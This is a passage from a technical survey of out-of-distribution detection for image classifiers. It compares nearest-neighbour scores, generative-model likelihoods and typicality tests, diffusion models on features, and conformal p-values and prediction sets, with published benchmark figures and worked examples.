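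### Separating the score from the training

The best-known results for KNN come from networks trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. Sun and colleagues call the score KNN+ on these networks and KNN on an ordinary classifier. They also tested SSD+, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to contrastively trained features.

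Their average FPR95 values, published in 2022, were as follows. They count ID as the positive class.

| Score | Training | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | Ordinary | 49.95% | 57.67% | 66.95% |
| ODIN | Ordinary | 30.02% | 38.43% | 56.48% |
| Mahalanobis | Ordinary | 35.88% | 37.94% | 87.43% |
| KNN | Ordinary | – | 29.15% | 54.68% |
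| SSD+ | Contrastive | 16.21% | 16.52% | 63.24% |
| KNN+ | Contrastive | 12.16% | 11.07% | 38.47% |

Most of KNN+'s advantage over Mahalanobis on DenseNet-101 comes from contrastive training. KNN+ had an FPR95 of 12.16%, compared with 35.88% for Mahalanobis on the ordinary classifier, but the Mahalanobis distance reached 16.21% on contrastive features. Training also mattered more on ResNet-18, where contrastive training cut the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance by 21 points, while switching from Mahalanobis to KNN on the ordinary classifier cut it by 9.

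The contrastive ResNet-18 also trained for 500 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary one, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the contrastive loss and how much from longer training.

On ImageNet the choice of score mattered more. KNN beat the Mahalanobis distance by 33 points with ordinary training and by 25 with contrastive training. Its lead over the other ordinary scores was much less secure, because it came entirely from the textures dataset, where KNN had an FPR95 of 10.9% against 53.7% for energy. Energy and ODIN both did better than KNN on the other three datasets, which contain nature photographs and scenes. Energy also had a higher average AUROC than KNN, 86.2% against 84.4%. Contrastive training improved KNN on those three datasets and made it slightly worse on textures.

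KNN's advantage over Mahalanobis does not hold for every network. With a vision transformer, Sun and colleagues found KNN better on all four datasets. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a transformer of the same design and found Mahalanobis better, with an average FPR95 of 39.3% compared with 54.5% for KNN.

Newer results also conflict. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that nearest-neighbour distance was more accurate and faster than a Mahalanobis approach on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, a multi-scale version of the Mahalanobis distance performed better.

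### Choosing k and limiting the cost

With a very small k, one mislabelled or unusual training image can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. A larger k reduces this risk but can reach beyond a small class. If a class has 500 training images, the 1,000th neighbour of even a typical member must lie outside that class.

Sun and colleagues chose k on validation data, which gave 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. On radar images, however, Rainey and colleagues saw no significant difference between k = 1, 10 and 100.

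KNN needs more storage than a Gaussian score because it keeps the training features. For ImageNet, 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers take about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The class means and shared covariance for the Mahalanobis distance take about 25 megabytes.

Nearest-neighbour search is fast with suitable software. In the ImageNet experiments, scoring an image took 7.0 milliseconds with maximum softmax probability (MSP), 10.3 with KNN on the full training set and 35.8 with Mahalanobis distance.

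Keeping a random 1% of the training features removes most of the remaining search time. k has to shrink in proportion, from 1,000 to 10, to keep k/n in the density formula the same. With this change, KNN+ took 7.0 milliseconds per image, and its FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The smaller k makes the density estimate noisier, since its relative random error is roughly 1/√k (about 3% for k = 1,000 and 32% for k = 10), but the added noise hardly affected detection in this test.

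### Nearest-neighbour guidance

KNN does not use the classifier's decision boundaries. Park and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The fox's features may lie between the two classes and close to both, so its neighbour distance is small even though the classifier has low confidence in either label. Far from the training data, the distance is large but the classifier can be very confident.

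Ghosal and colleagues' results fit this description. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, KNN had a lower FPR95 than the energy score on far-OOD images (18.5% against 28.4%) but a higher one on near-OOD images (58.3% against 50.6%).

Nearest-neighbour guidance (NNGuide) multiplies the classifier's confidence by a measure of similarity to the training data:

NNGuide(x) = s(x) · (1/k) Σ sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z)

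Here s is usually the energy score with its sign reversed, so a low result indicates an OOD input. The sum is over the k stored images with the largest values of sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z), where sᵢ is the classifier's confidence on stored image i. This weighting gives more influence to training images that the model classifies with high confidence and less to unusual ones.

Suppose the chosen neighbours all have a confidence of 15. An ordinary dog with a confidence of 12 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 12 × 15 × 0.9 = 162. A far-OOD image with a confidence of 14 and a cosine of 0.4 scores 84, and a fox with a confidence of 6 and a cosine of 0.85 scores 76.5. The product puts the dog well above both, whereas confidence alone would rank the far-OOD image as more familiar than the dog, and similarity alone would barely separate the fox from the dog.

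Park and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 1% of the training features and k = 10. The results are averages over five OOD datasets:

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---:|
| KNN | 42.7% |
| Energy | 40.0% |
| NNGuide without weighting neighbours by confidence | 36.2% |
| Simple product of the KNN and energy scores | 33.5% |
| NNGuide's similarity term alone | 30.3% |
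| NNGuide | 27.8% |

The similarity term alone accounts for most of the improvement, and it differs from KNN mainly in its confidence weighting. NNGuide helps less when the classifier is weak. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered the energy score's FPR95 only from 66.3% to 64.6%. NNGuide's rank among other scores also changes with the kind of shift.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses class information differently. It measures the distance to the k-th neighbour within each class, using logits instead of features, and subtracts the average distance to the other classes from the smallest distance. With three classes, distances of 1, 5 and 5 give a score of 1 − 5 = −4, while distances of 1, 1 and 5 give 1 − 3 = −2. The second input is just as close to its nearest class, but it scores as more out-of-distribution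 because it is equally close to another class.

### Distances in another model's features

Feature collapse can place an unfamiliar image so close to training images in feature space that neither neighbour distances nor Gaussian densities distinguish it from them. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, avoid depending on the classifier's features by measuring distances between embeddings (feature vectors) from a separate model. They accept the classifier's prediction if at least N training images lie within a distance L of the input, or equivalently if the distance to the N-th nearest neighbour is at most L.

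Each embedding model's score measures how much the accuracy of accepted predictions rose as coverage fell, from 0 for no gain to 1 for the maximum possible gain. For one transformer classifier, tested on a newer collection of photographs of the ImageNet classes, distances from DINOv2 scored 0.45 and distances from the much smaller MobileNet-V2 scored 0.19. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Combining the best embedding model with weaker ones lowered the score to 0.36.

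A classifier can still be correct on inputs with a large neighbour distance. Rainey and colleagues trained radar classifiers on simulated images with heavy added noise and tested them on the same kind of images without the noise. Across the four classifiers they examined closely, KNN with k = 1 flagged between 48% and 92% of these clean images. The classifiers labelled 92% to 98% of the flagged images correctly.

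On real radar images taken from similar angles, the distance was a better indicator of errors. Accuracy was 52% to 78% on flagged images and 76% to 92% on accepted ones. Rejecting every flagged image would still discard many correct answers.

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, tests whether errors become more common as distance increases. It sorts test samples by their mean cosine distance to the nearest training samples, divides them into ten equal groups and measures the error rate in each. If the error rate does not rise with distance, the distance may still detect unfamiliar inputs, but it is a poor reason to reject the model's answers.

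## Densities learned by generative models: pixels against latent space

Generative models can produce new examples that resemble their training data. Many can also compute the probability density of a given input, usually called its likelihood, and the negative log-likelihood can serve as an OOD score. These models need no class labels and can learn densities of almost any shape. Early work computed the densities from pixels, but these can be higher for unfamiliar images than for the training data.

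### How flows and diffusion models compute a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size. Training makes the vectors of the training images resemble samples from a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log-density of z. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. In one dimension, if f doubles all distances, the density of x is twice the density of z.

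A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the determinant of a general 3,072 by 3,072 matrix is slow to compute. Flows such as Glow therefore use layers that leave half the values unchanged and scale and shift each of the others by amounts computed from the unchanged half. The log-determinant of such a layer is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a network sees data with varying amounts of added Gaussian noise and predicts the noise. Its prediction also gives an estimate of the gradient of the log-density, which is the direction in which the noisy data become more probable. These gradients define a smooth path, called the probability flow, from each input to a point in nearly Gaussian noise. The likelihood adds up the volume changes along the path:

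log p(x) = log p_T(z(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·v(z(t), t) dt

where z(t) is the position at time t, v is the velocity and ∇·v is the rate at which neighbouring paths spread apart. A numerical solver follows the path, so scoring one input takes many passes through the network.

Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN predict each pixel value from the previous ones and add up the log-probabilities. Variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and reconstruct it, give only an approximate likelihood.

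### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained one small Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. They computed each model's likelihood for test images from its own dataset and from an unfamiliar one. The results are in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

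| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. For CIFAR-10, the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few outliers could not explain the difference.

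PixelCNN and a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet gave house numbers a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

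Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused house numbers to get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was higher by more than enough to reverse the order. However, a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers.

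For this version, they approximated the difference in average log-likelihood between the unfamiliar data q and the training data p. If both have the same mean x₀, it is roughly

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p)]

where Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariances of the pixel values. The log-density curves downwards here, so data with less variance get a higher likelihood. The variances of the house numbers, summed over pixels, were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. In the paper's phrase, the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10. Making images greyer reduces their variance, and it did raise their likelihood. The approximation is crude, but it explains why the failure runs in only one direction.

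### Low-level statistics

Pixel log-likelihood is a sum over every pixel, and most pixels carry little information about what an image shows. If each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image is 0.1 bits easier to predict, the log-likelihood rises by about 307 bits, which can outweigh the evidence from the object itself.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a PixelCNN++ model on FashionMNIST and found that an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black background pixels. Handwritten digits have a lot of black background, so they got high likelihoods. The study found a similar problem in DNA, where the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on how many of its letters were G or C.

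Flows have a related weakness. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) showed that flows learn local correlations between pixels and general-purpose transformations that are not specific to the training images. A flow that has learned that neighbouring pixels tend to match will also assign high likelihood to smooth images of other subjects. Changing the layer design improved detection, so the weakness comes partly from the network and not only from the use of likelihood.

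These explanations don't account for why the CIFAR-10 model never generates house numbers, despite giving them such a high density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes that simple images vary in fewer directions, so they can occupy a region that is dense but extremely thin. For example, a strip of length 1 and width 0.001 that holds 1% of the probability has a density of 10, while a square of side 1 that holds the other 99% has a density of only 0.99, yet 99% of random samples will come from the square. The paper therefore combines the likelihood with an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension, using a threshold for each, and this worked much better than likelihood alone.

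### Likely inputs and typical inputs

High density and high probability can come apart even in a plain Gaussian. In a standard Gaussian with 512 dimensions,

log p(x) = −256 log(2π) − ½‖x‖²

The squared length of a sample is the sum of 512 squared standard normal values, so it has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. Samples therefore lie near a distance of √512 ≈ 22.6 from the centre, and nearly all of them lie between 20.5 and 24.8. The log-density at 22.6 is 512/2 = 256 nats (natural-log units) lower than at the centre, so the density at the centre is e²⁵⁶ times as high. Samples still practically never fall near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in this space multiplies its volume by 2⁻⁵¹².

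A score based on low density would rate the centre as the most ordinary input possible. A typicality test instead flags inputs whose log-density is unusually low or unusually high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, designed one for a batch of M inputs. It flags the batch if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

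where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. Repeated sampling from held-out ID data sets ε so that about 1% of ordinary batches are flagged.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images as out-of-distribution, and every batch of ten. Most OOD scores have to work on single images, and the result for pairs suggests the test would be weak there.

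The method performed poorly on some shifts even with large batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images matched those of the faces almost exactly, so no rule based on those likelihoods alone could separate them.

The test also depends on how well the model has learned the data. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, generated data from a mixture of 20 Gaussians in 100 dimensions and fitted five mixtures of the same form. Each fitted mixture used only about 12 of its 20 components and filled some of the empty space between the true clusters. Only about 40% of samples from each fitted mixture were typical of the true one. Laine and Tomlin propose training several density models and flagging any input that is atypical under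 at least one of them.

Even with a perfect model, the log-density reduces an input to one number. A vector of 512 ones has length √512, so it passes the typicality test for the Gaussian above, although 512 random draws would never all equal one. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) can test a single input by mapping it to the noise space of a continuous flow and checking how well the result fits Gaussian noise. Such a test can use the pattern of the values as well as their overall size. But it still produces one number, so the limit that Jaziri and colleagues proved for single-number scores also applies to it.

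### Likelihood ratios

Another remedy is to subtract what the background contributes. Ren and colleagues train a second model of the same design on corrupted inputs, in which random pixel values or DNA letters have been replaced. A corruption rate of 10% to 20% usually worked well. The corruption destroys most of the meaningful structure but leaves the general statistics. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

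where p₀ is the background model's density. A low ratio signals OOD. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| DNA from known bacteria | DNA from bacteria discovered later | 62.6% | 75.5% |

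On the two image datasets, the likelihood ranks most pairs in the wrong order. Flipping its sign would put most of those pairs in the right order, but the flipped score would fail wherever the unfamiliar images are more complex than the training data.

The ratio also beat the study's classifier-based scores. The closest was the Mahalanobis distance on FashionMNIST, at 94.2%, and an adapted version of ODIN on DNA, at 69.7%. Ren and colleagues tuned the corruption rate on OOD data that was different from the test set. For FashionMNIST they used images of letters, which are similar to digits, so the 99.4% may be somewhat optimistic for a user who has no such examples.

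### When density is the right score

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, shows what the ideal score would be. No ranking can beat the ratio

p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

where p_OOD is the density of the unfamiliar inputs. If those inputs are uniformly distributed, the numerator is a constant, and ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by low ID density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this argument to prove that density alone then gives the best possible AUROC. A background model, as in the likelihood ratio, replaces the uniform distribution with a more specific guess.

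A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another. Suppose a measurement x has the density e⁻ˣ for positive x. The density is 0.82 at x = 0.2 and 0.14 at x = 2, so 2 looks more unusual. If an instrument records log x instead, the density becomes x·e⁻ˣ, which is 0.16 at x = 0.2 and 0.27 at x = 2, so 0.2 now looks more unusual even though the measurements are the same.

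Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, for almost any continuous distribution, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density completely flat, so that neither a density score nor a typicality test can separate any two inputs. Other changes of coordinates can give each point almost any density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Even if a model maps its data to a perfect Gaussian, outliers are therefore not guaranteed to land in the Gaussian's low-density regions.

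*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example where a change of coordinates lines up the ordinary data with the anomalies, so flagging low-density points fails to find the anomalies. Density ratios avoid this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, but they still require a guess about what the anomalies look like.

These results show that density isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it must fail in any particular space. Choosing a space means making an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs. In pixel space, a uniform distribution produces almost nothing but coloured noise, so the optimality result there applies to noise images, not to photographs of house numbers. A trained network's features are a more plausible space for density, since they discard much of the background detail, but whether unfamiliar images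 spread out evenly there is an empirical question. Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation could always make their distribution uniform, but finding it would seem to require already knowing how the images are distributed.

### Diffusion models on features

Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that the classifier tended to make errors on inputs whose features had a low probability under that model. Two studies from 2025 fitted diffusion models to features instead and compared them with standard post-hoc scores.

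Järve and colleagues trained a variational diffusion model, which learns its own noise schedule, on the features of the ResNet-18 classifiers supplied with OpenOOD. They chose six of that benchmark's best performers as baselines, which makes the comparison demanding. The table gives AUROCs for three of those baselines, two diffusion scores, and a single Gaussian that ignores class labels and correlations between features.

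| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% | 82.6% / 88.1% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% / 91.1% | 81.1% / 79.7% | 82.9% / 91.1% |
| Diffusion, full likelihood | 87.3% / 91.7% | 76.2% / 79.4% | 52.2% / 63.8% |
| Diffusion, Gaussian term only | 89.4% / 92.5% | 75.9% / 78.1% | 59.1% / 71.1% |
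| Single Gaussian | 69.2% / 75.4% | 70.5% / 67.2% | 70.9% / 77.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood is competitive, a large improvement on the results from pixels. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it is close to chance for near-OOD images and worse than the single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. Conditioning the model on the class made the ImageNet-200 results slightly worse.

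The Gaussian term alone, without the term for volume changes, did better than the full likelihood on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. The volume term also caused Glow's failure on house numbers, so testing the two terms separately may be worthwhile.

The same study proposes a score that is more stable than likelihood. It measures how well the diffusion model predicts noise when conditioned on each of the classifier's top five classes, then compares the errors across those classes. On ImageNet-200, it reached 80.9% for near-OOD images and 85.7% for far-OOD images. However, the score relies on what the classifier has learned about the classes and is not a density.

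Training took about 200 minutes on one V100 graphics processor for each CIFAR dataset and 1,130 minutes for ImageNet-200. Fitting the single Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the original failure in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but the order reversed when the model was trained on ResNet-18 features of the same images.

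They then varied the encoder, using ImageNet-1K as ID data, and averaged the AUROC over four OOD datasets. The table shows three scores that need no labels. "Residual" measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MAE (transformer, no labels) | 66.6% | 65.5% | 63.8% |
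| DINO (transformer, no labels) | 87.3% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2 (transformer, no labels) | 93.1% | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| ViT (transformer, trained with labels) | 92.5% | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| BiT (convolutional, trained with labels) | 85.2% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-50-D (convolutional, trained with labels) | 89.7% | 86.7% | 83.2% |

On the ViT, a version of the diffusion model that also uses the predicted class reached 96.4%. ViM, which combines the logits with the residual, reached 96.2%, the Mahalanobis distance 96.0%, energy 94.9%, ODIN 94.6% and MSP 89.4%. On the other five supervised encoders, ViM beat the diffusion model by 1.5 to 8 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that convolutional features are harder to model because they have more dimensions.

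This diffusion model needed much less compute. It trained in about 12 minutes on an RTX 4090 graphics processor and scored 1,500 feature vectors a second. That is fast enough for many uses, but the Mahalanobis distance needs no such training.

### The density model and the encoder

The choice of encoder affected AUROC more than the choice of score. Changing the encoder from MAE to DINOv2 raised the diffusion model's AUROC by 29 points, while the three scores differed by less than 3 points on any one self-supervised encoder. The encoder also mattered for tissue images, where the diffusion likelihood separated tumours from healthy tissue with an AUROC of 61.3% on DINO features and 89.4% on features from Uni, an encoder trained on pathology images.

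The encoder may help partly because its training data included some of the objects treated as out-of-distribution. DINOv2's training set is very large, and most of the supervised encoders were trained on ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes than the 1,000 used as ID data. Training on those objects would help the encoder separate them from the ID classes.

The choice of density model still affects OOD detection. Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models with various settings on DINOv2 features, and those that fitted the ID data better also detected OOD images better. On the CIFAR datasets, diffusion beat the single Gaussian by 5 to 20 points with the same encoder. But on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, the diffusion likelihood scored 29 points below nearest neighbours with identical features.

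A badly fitted density can thus give poor results even with a good encoder, and a well-fitted one has improved little on simpler scores computed from the same features. The case for a diffusion likelihood is strongest when the encoder is a transformer and no class labels are available. In that setting, it beat the nearest-neighbour score by 2.7 points on ViT features but only tied with it on DINOv2 features. With a fixed amount of computing time, an operator will usually gain more by trying another encoder with a nearest-neighbour score than by training a diffusion model on the first encoder's features.

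## Conformal prediction: what it adds to a score and what it does not

Conformal prediction turns a score into a p-value by ranking it against the scores of a calibration set of held-out ID inputs. A p-value of 0.005 means the same thing whichever score it came from, while an energy of −4 or a neighbour distance of 0.9 means little by itself. The method works with any post-hoc score and assumes nothing about the shape of the data distribution. But it only controls the false-alarm rate, so how many shifted inputs the detector catches still depends on the score.

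### From a score to a p-value

For a calibration set of n inputs and a score s, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The 1 added to the numerator counts the new input itself, so with n calibration inputs p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which is 0.001 here.

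The detector flags every input with p ≤ α, which guarantees that it flags an ID input with probability at most α. If the new input is ID, it is one of 1,000 inputs from the same source, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. At α = 0.05, the detector flags it only if it ranks among the top 50, which happens 5% of the time. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. This rule puts the threshold at the 50th-highest calibration score, so an operator who already accepts 95% of held-out inputs is doing almost the same thing.

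The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration inputs and the new ID input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption, but reusing the training images as calibration data violates it. With a nearest-neighbour score, for example, each training image would be at distance zero from its own stored features, so new ID images would look too unusual and cause too many alarms. The assumption also fails when the camera or scanner changes, and the false alarm rate can then exceed α even if the operator regards the new images as ordinary.

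The guarantee does not limit how many shifted inputs a detector misses. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it, but at α = 0.05 would catch only 5% of shifted inputs. A misleading score can do worse. The pixel likelihood that Ren and colleagues computed for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 9.5% on house numbers. With conformal p-values, it would still falsely flag at most 5% of ID images, but with an AUROC that low, it could catch at most a tenth of the house numbers.

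*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies conformal prediction to specialised language models. Its score measures how much dropout (randomly switching off units) a model tolerates on an input, on the hypothesis that models tolerate more on familiar text. The bound on false alarms holds even if that hypothesis is wrong, but detecting unfamiliar text depends on it.

A p-value of 0.005 means that about five in 1,000 ID inputs would score at least this high, not that the input has a 0.5% chance of being ID. If fewer than five in 1,000 inputs are shifted, most alarms at this threshold will be false.

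### Why the AUROC stays the same

The p-value falls as the score rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the score, apart from ties. AUROC depends only on that order. As an example, we can use the six images from the first section and a tiny calibration set with scores of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Image | Score | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| ID | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| ID | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| OOD | 0.4 | 0.6 |
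| ID | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| OOD | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| OOD | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The images with scores of 0.6 and 0.7 now tie, because no calibration score lies between them. The tie lowers the AUROC from 89% to 83%. A larger calibration set removes most ties, but every input that scores above the whole calibration set still gets the same p-value.

If a results table lists "conformal" beside MSP, the entry must therefore refer to a particular underlying score. Applying conformal prediction to MSP or nearest-neighbour distance leaves the AUROC of either score practically unchanged. If a paper reports a large gain from "conformal detection", the gain comes from the score or from some additional step.

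Calibrating each class separately is one step that can change the ranking. Suppose one image lies at a distance of 5 from a compact class, where only 1% of the calibration images are at least that far out, and another lies at a distance of 6 from a varied class, where 30% are. The second image is more unusual by raw distance, but the first is more unusual by class p-value, at about 0.01 compared with 0.30.

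Known outliers can also change the order. *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* (Liang, Sesia and Sun, 2022) uses them to reweight the standard p-values. This requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, which a detector that relies only on ID data does not need.

### Prediction-set size as a score

Conformal prediction is better known as a way to build prediction sets. Instead of one label, the classifier outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a common construction:

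1. For each calibration image, compute one minus the softmax probability of the correct class.
2. Sort these n values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q̂. With 999 images and α = 0.05, it is the 950th smallest.
3. For a new image, include every class with a softmax probability of at least 1 − q̂.

Sets tend to be larger for difficult images, which suggests using their size as an OOD score. But a shifted image can get a set of almost any size. If q̂ is 0.7, a class needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set, and three unfamiliar images might give these results:

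| Highest softmax probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | One class |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 | Three classes |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Empty |

The first image gets the same kind of set as an easy ID image, because calibration does not remove the classifier's overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The other two images look suspicious, but a rule that flags large sets would catch only the second, and a rule that flags empty sets would catch only the third. With this construction, a set is empty exactly when MSP is below 1 − q̂, so flagging empty sets is the same as thresholding MSP. Set size is also a coarse score, because with ten classes it can take only 11 values (0 to 10), so many inputs tie.

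The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to shifted images. If an image belongs to a new class, no set of known labels can contain the correct one. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) addresses this setting. Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that ordinary conformal sets lost their coverage when the test data came from a different domain, even though the classes stayed the same.

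### Sets built from class densities

Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) point out in *Cautious Deep Learning* that prediction sets built from softmax probabilities are most likely to be empty when every class has the same probability. Every class is plausible in that case, so the set should contain them all.

A conformal predictor can estimate how densely the training images of each class cover the feature space. It includes a class in the prediction set if that class's density at the new image is above a threshold, which is set so that a share 1 − α of the class's held-out images pass it. An ambiguous image can pass the threshold for several classes, while an outlier passes none. The set for an ID image omits the image's true class with probability at most α, so it is empty with probability at most α. This makes an empty set a valid OOD alarm, with a false-alarm rate of at most α.

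In the ImageNet experiment, the method returned an empty prediction set for all 100 images of random noise at α = 0.01, and for all 11 Jackson Pollock paintings tested at α = 0.5. A standard classifier assigned a probability above 50% to a class such as "coil" or "spider web" for seven of the paintings.

The noise result is strong because α was so low, although noise is easy to tell from photographs. The paintings are weaker evidence, since about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet images also got an empty set at α = 0.5. A photograph of a boxing match, a subject ImageNet lacks, got an empty set only when α was at least 0.55, so an operator who allowed 5% false alarms would have missed it.

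The thresholds guarantee the false-alarm rate even if the density estimate is poor. Hechtlinger and colleagues add that the estimate only needs to rank points in roughly the right order to produce good prediction sets, so its density values can be inaccurate. That makes it less surprising that a simple kernel density estimate worked on 2,048 features.

### Adding energy to the sets

Another remedy is to restore the size of the logits, which softmax discards. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) multiply each class's conformal score by a factor close to the log-sum-exp (the energy score with its sign reversed). The log-sum-exp was 32.49 for one correctly classified CIFAR-100 image and 14.08 for a misclassified one.

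Unfamiliar images tend to have a smaller factor, so more classes fall under the threshold. The table shows average set sizes at α = 0.1 for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with photographs of scenes as the OOD data. APS adds up the softmax probabilities from the most probable class down to the class in question, and RAPS also penalises large sets.

| Sets | CIFAR-100 (ID) | Scenes (OOD) |
|---|---:|---:|
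| APS | 3.17 | 6.18 |
| APS with energy | 3.16 | 86.76 |
| RAPS | 3.13 | 3.70 |
| RAPS with energy | 3.13 | 5.53 |

Without energy, RAPS sets were only 18% larger on the scenes than on ordinary images, so their size gave little warning. The jump to 86.76 for APS probably occurs because APS scores never exceed 1, so an image with a low enough factor admits every class. If the calibrated threshold were 20, an image with a factor of 32 would admit only classes with an APS score up to 0.62, whereas one with a factor of 14 would admit all 100. For many images, the set size then depends mainly on whether the energy passes a threshold.

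The gain also depends on α. At α = 0.05, adding energy to RAPS hardly changed the average set size on scenes (from 8.95 to 9.05) and mainly reduced it on ordinary images (from 8.17 to 6.18). Average sizes do not measure how well a cut-off would separate individual images, so an operator who only wants to detect shifts has little reason to prefer set size to the energy score itself.

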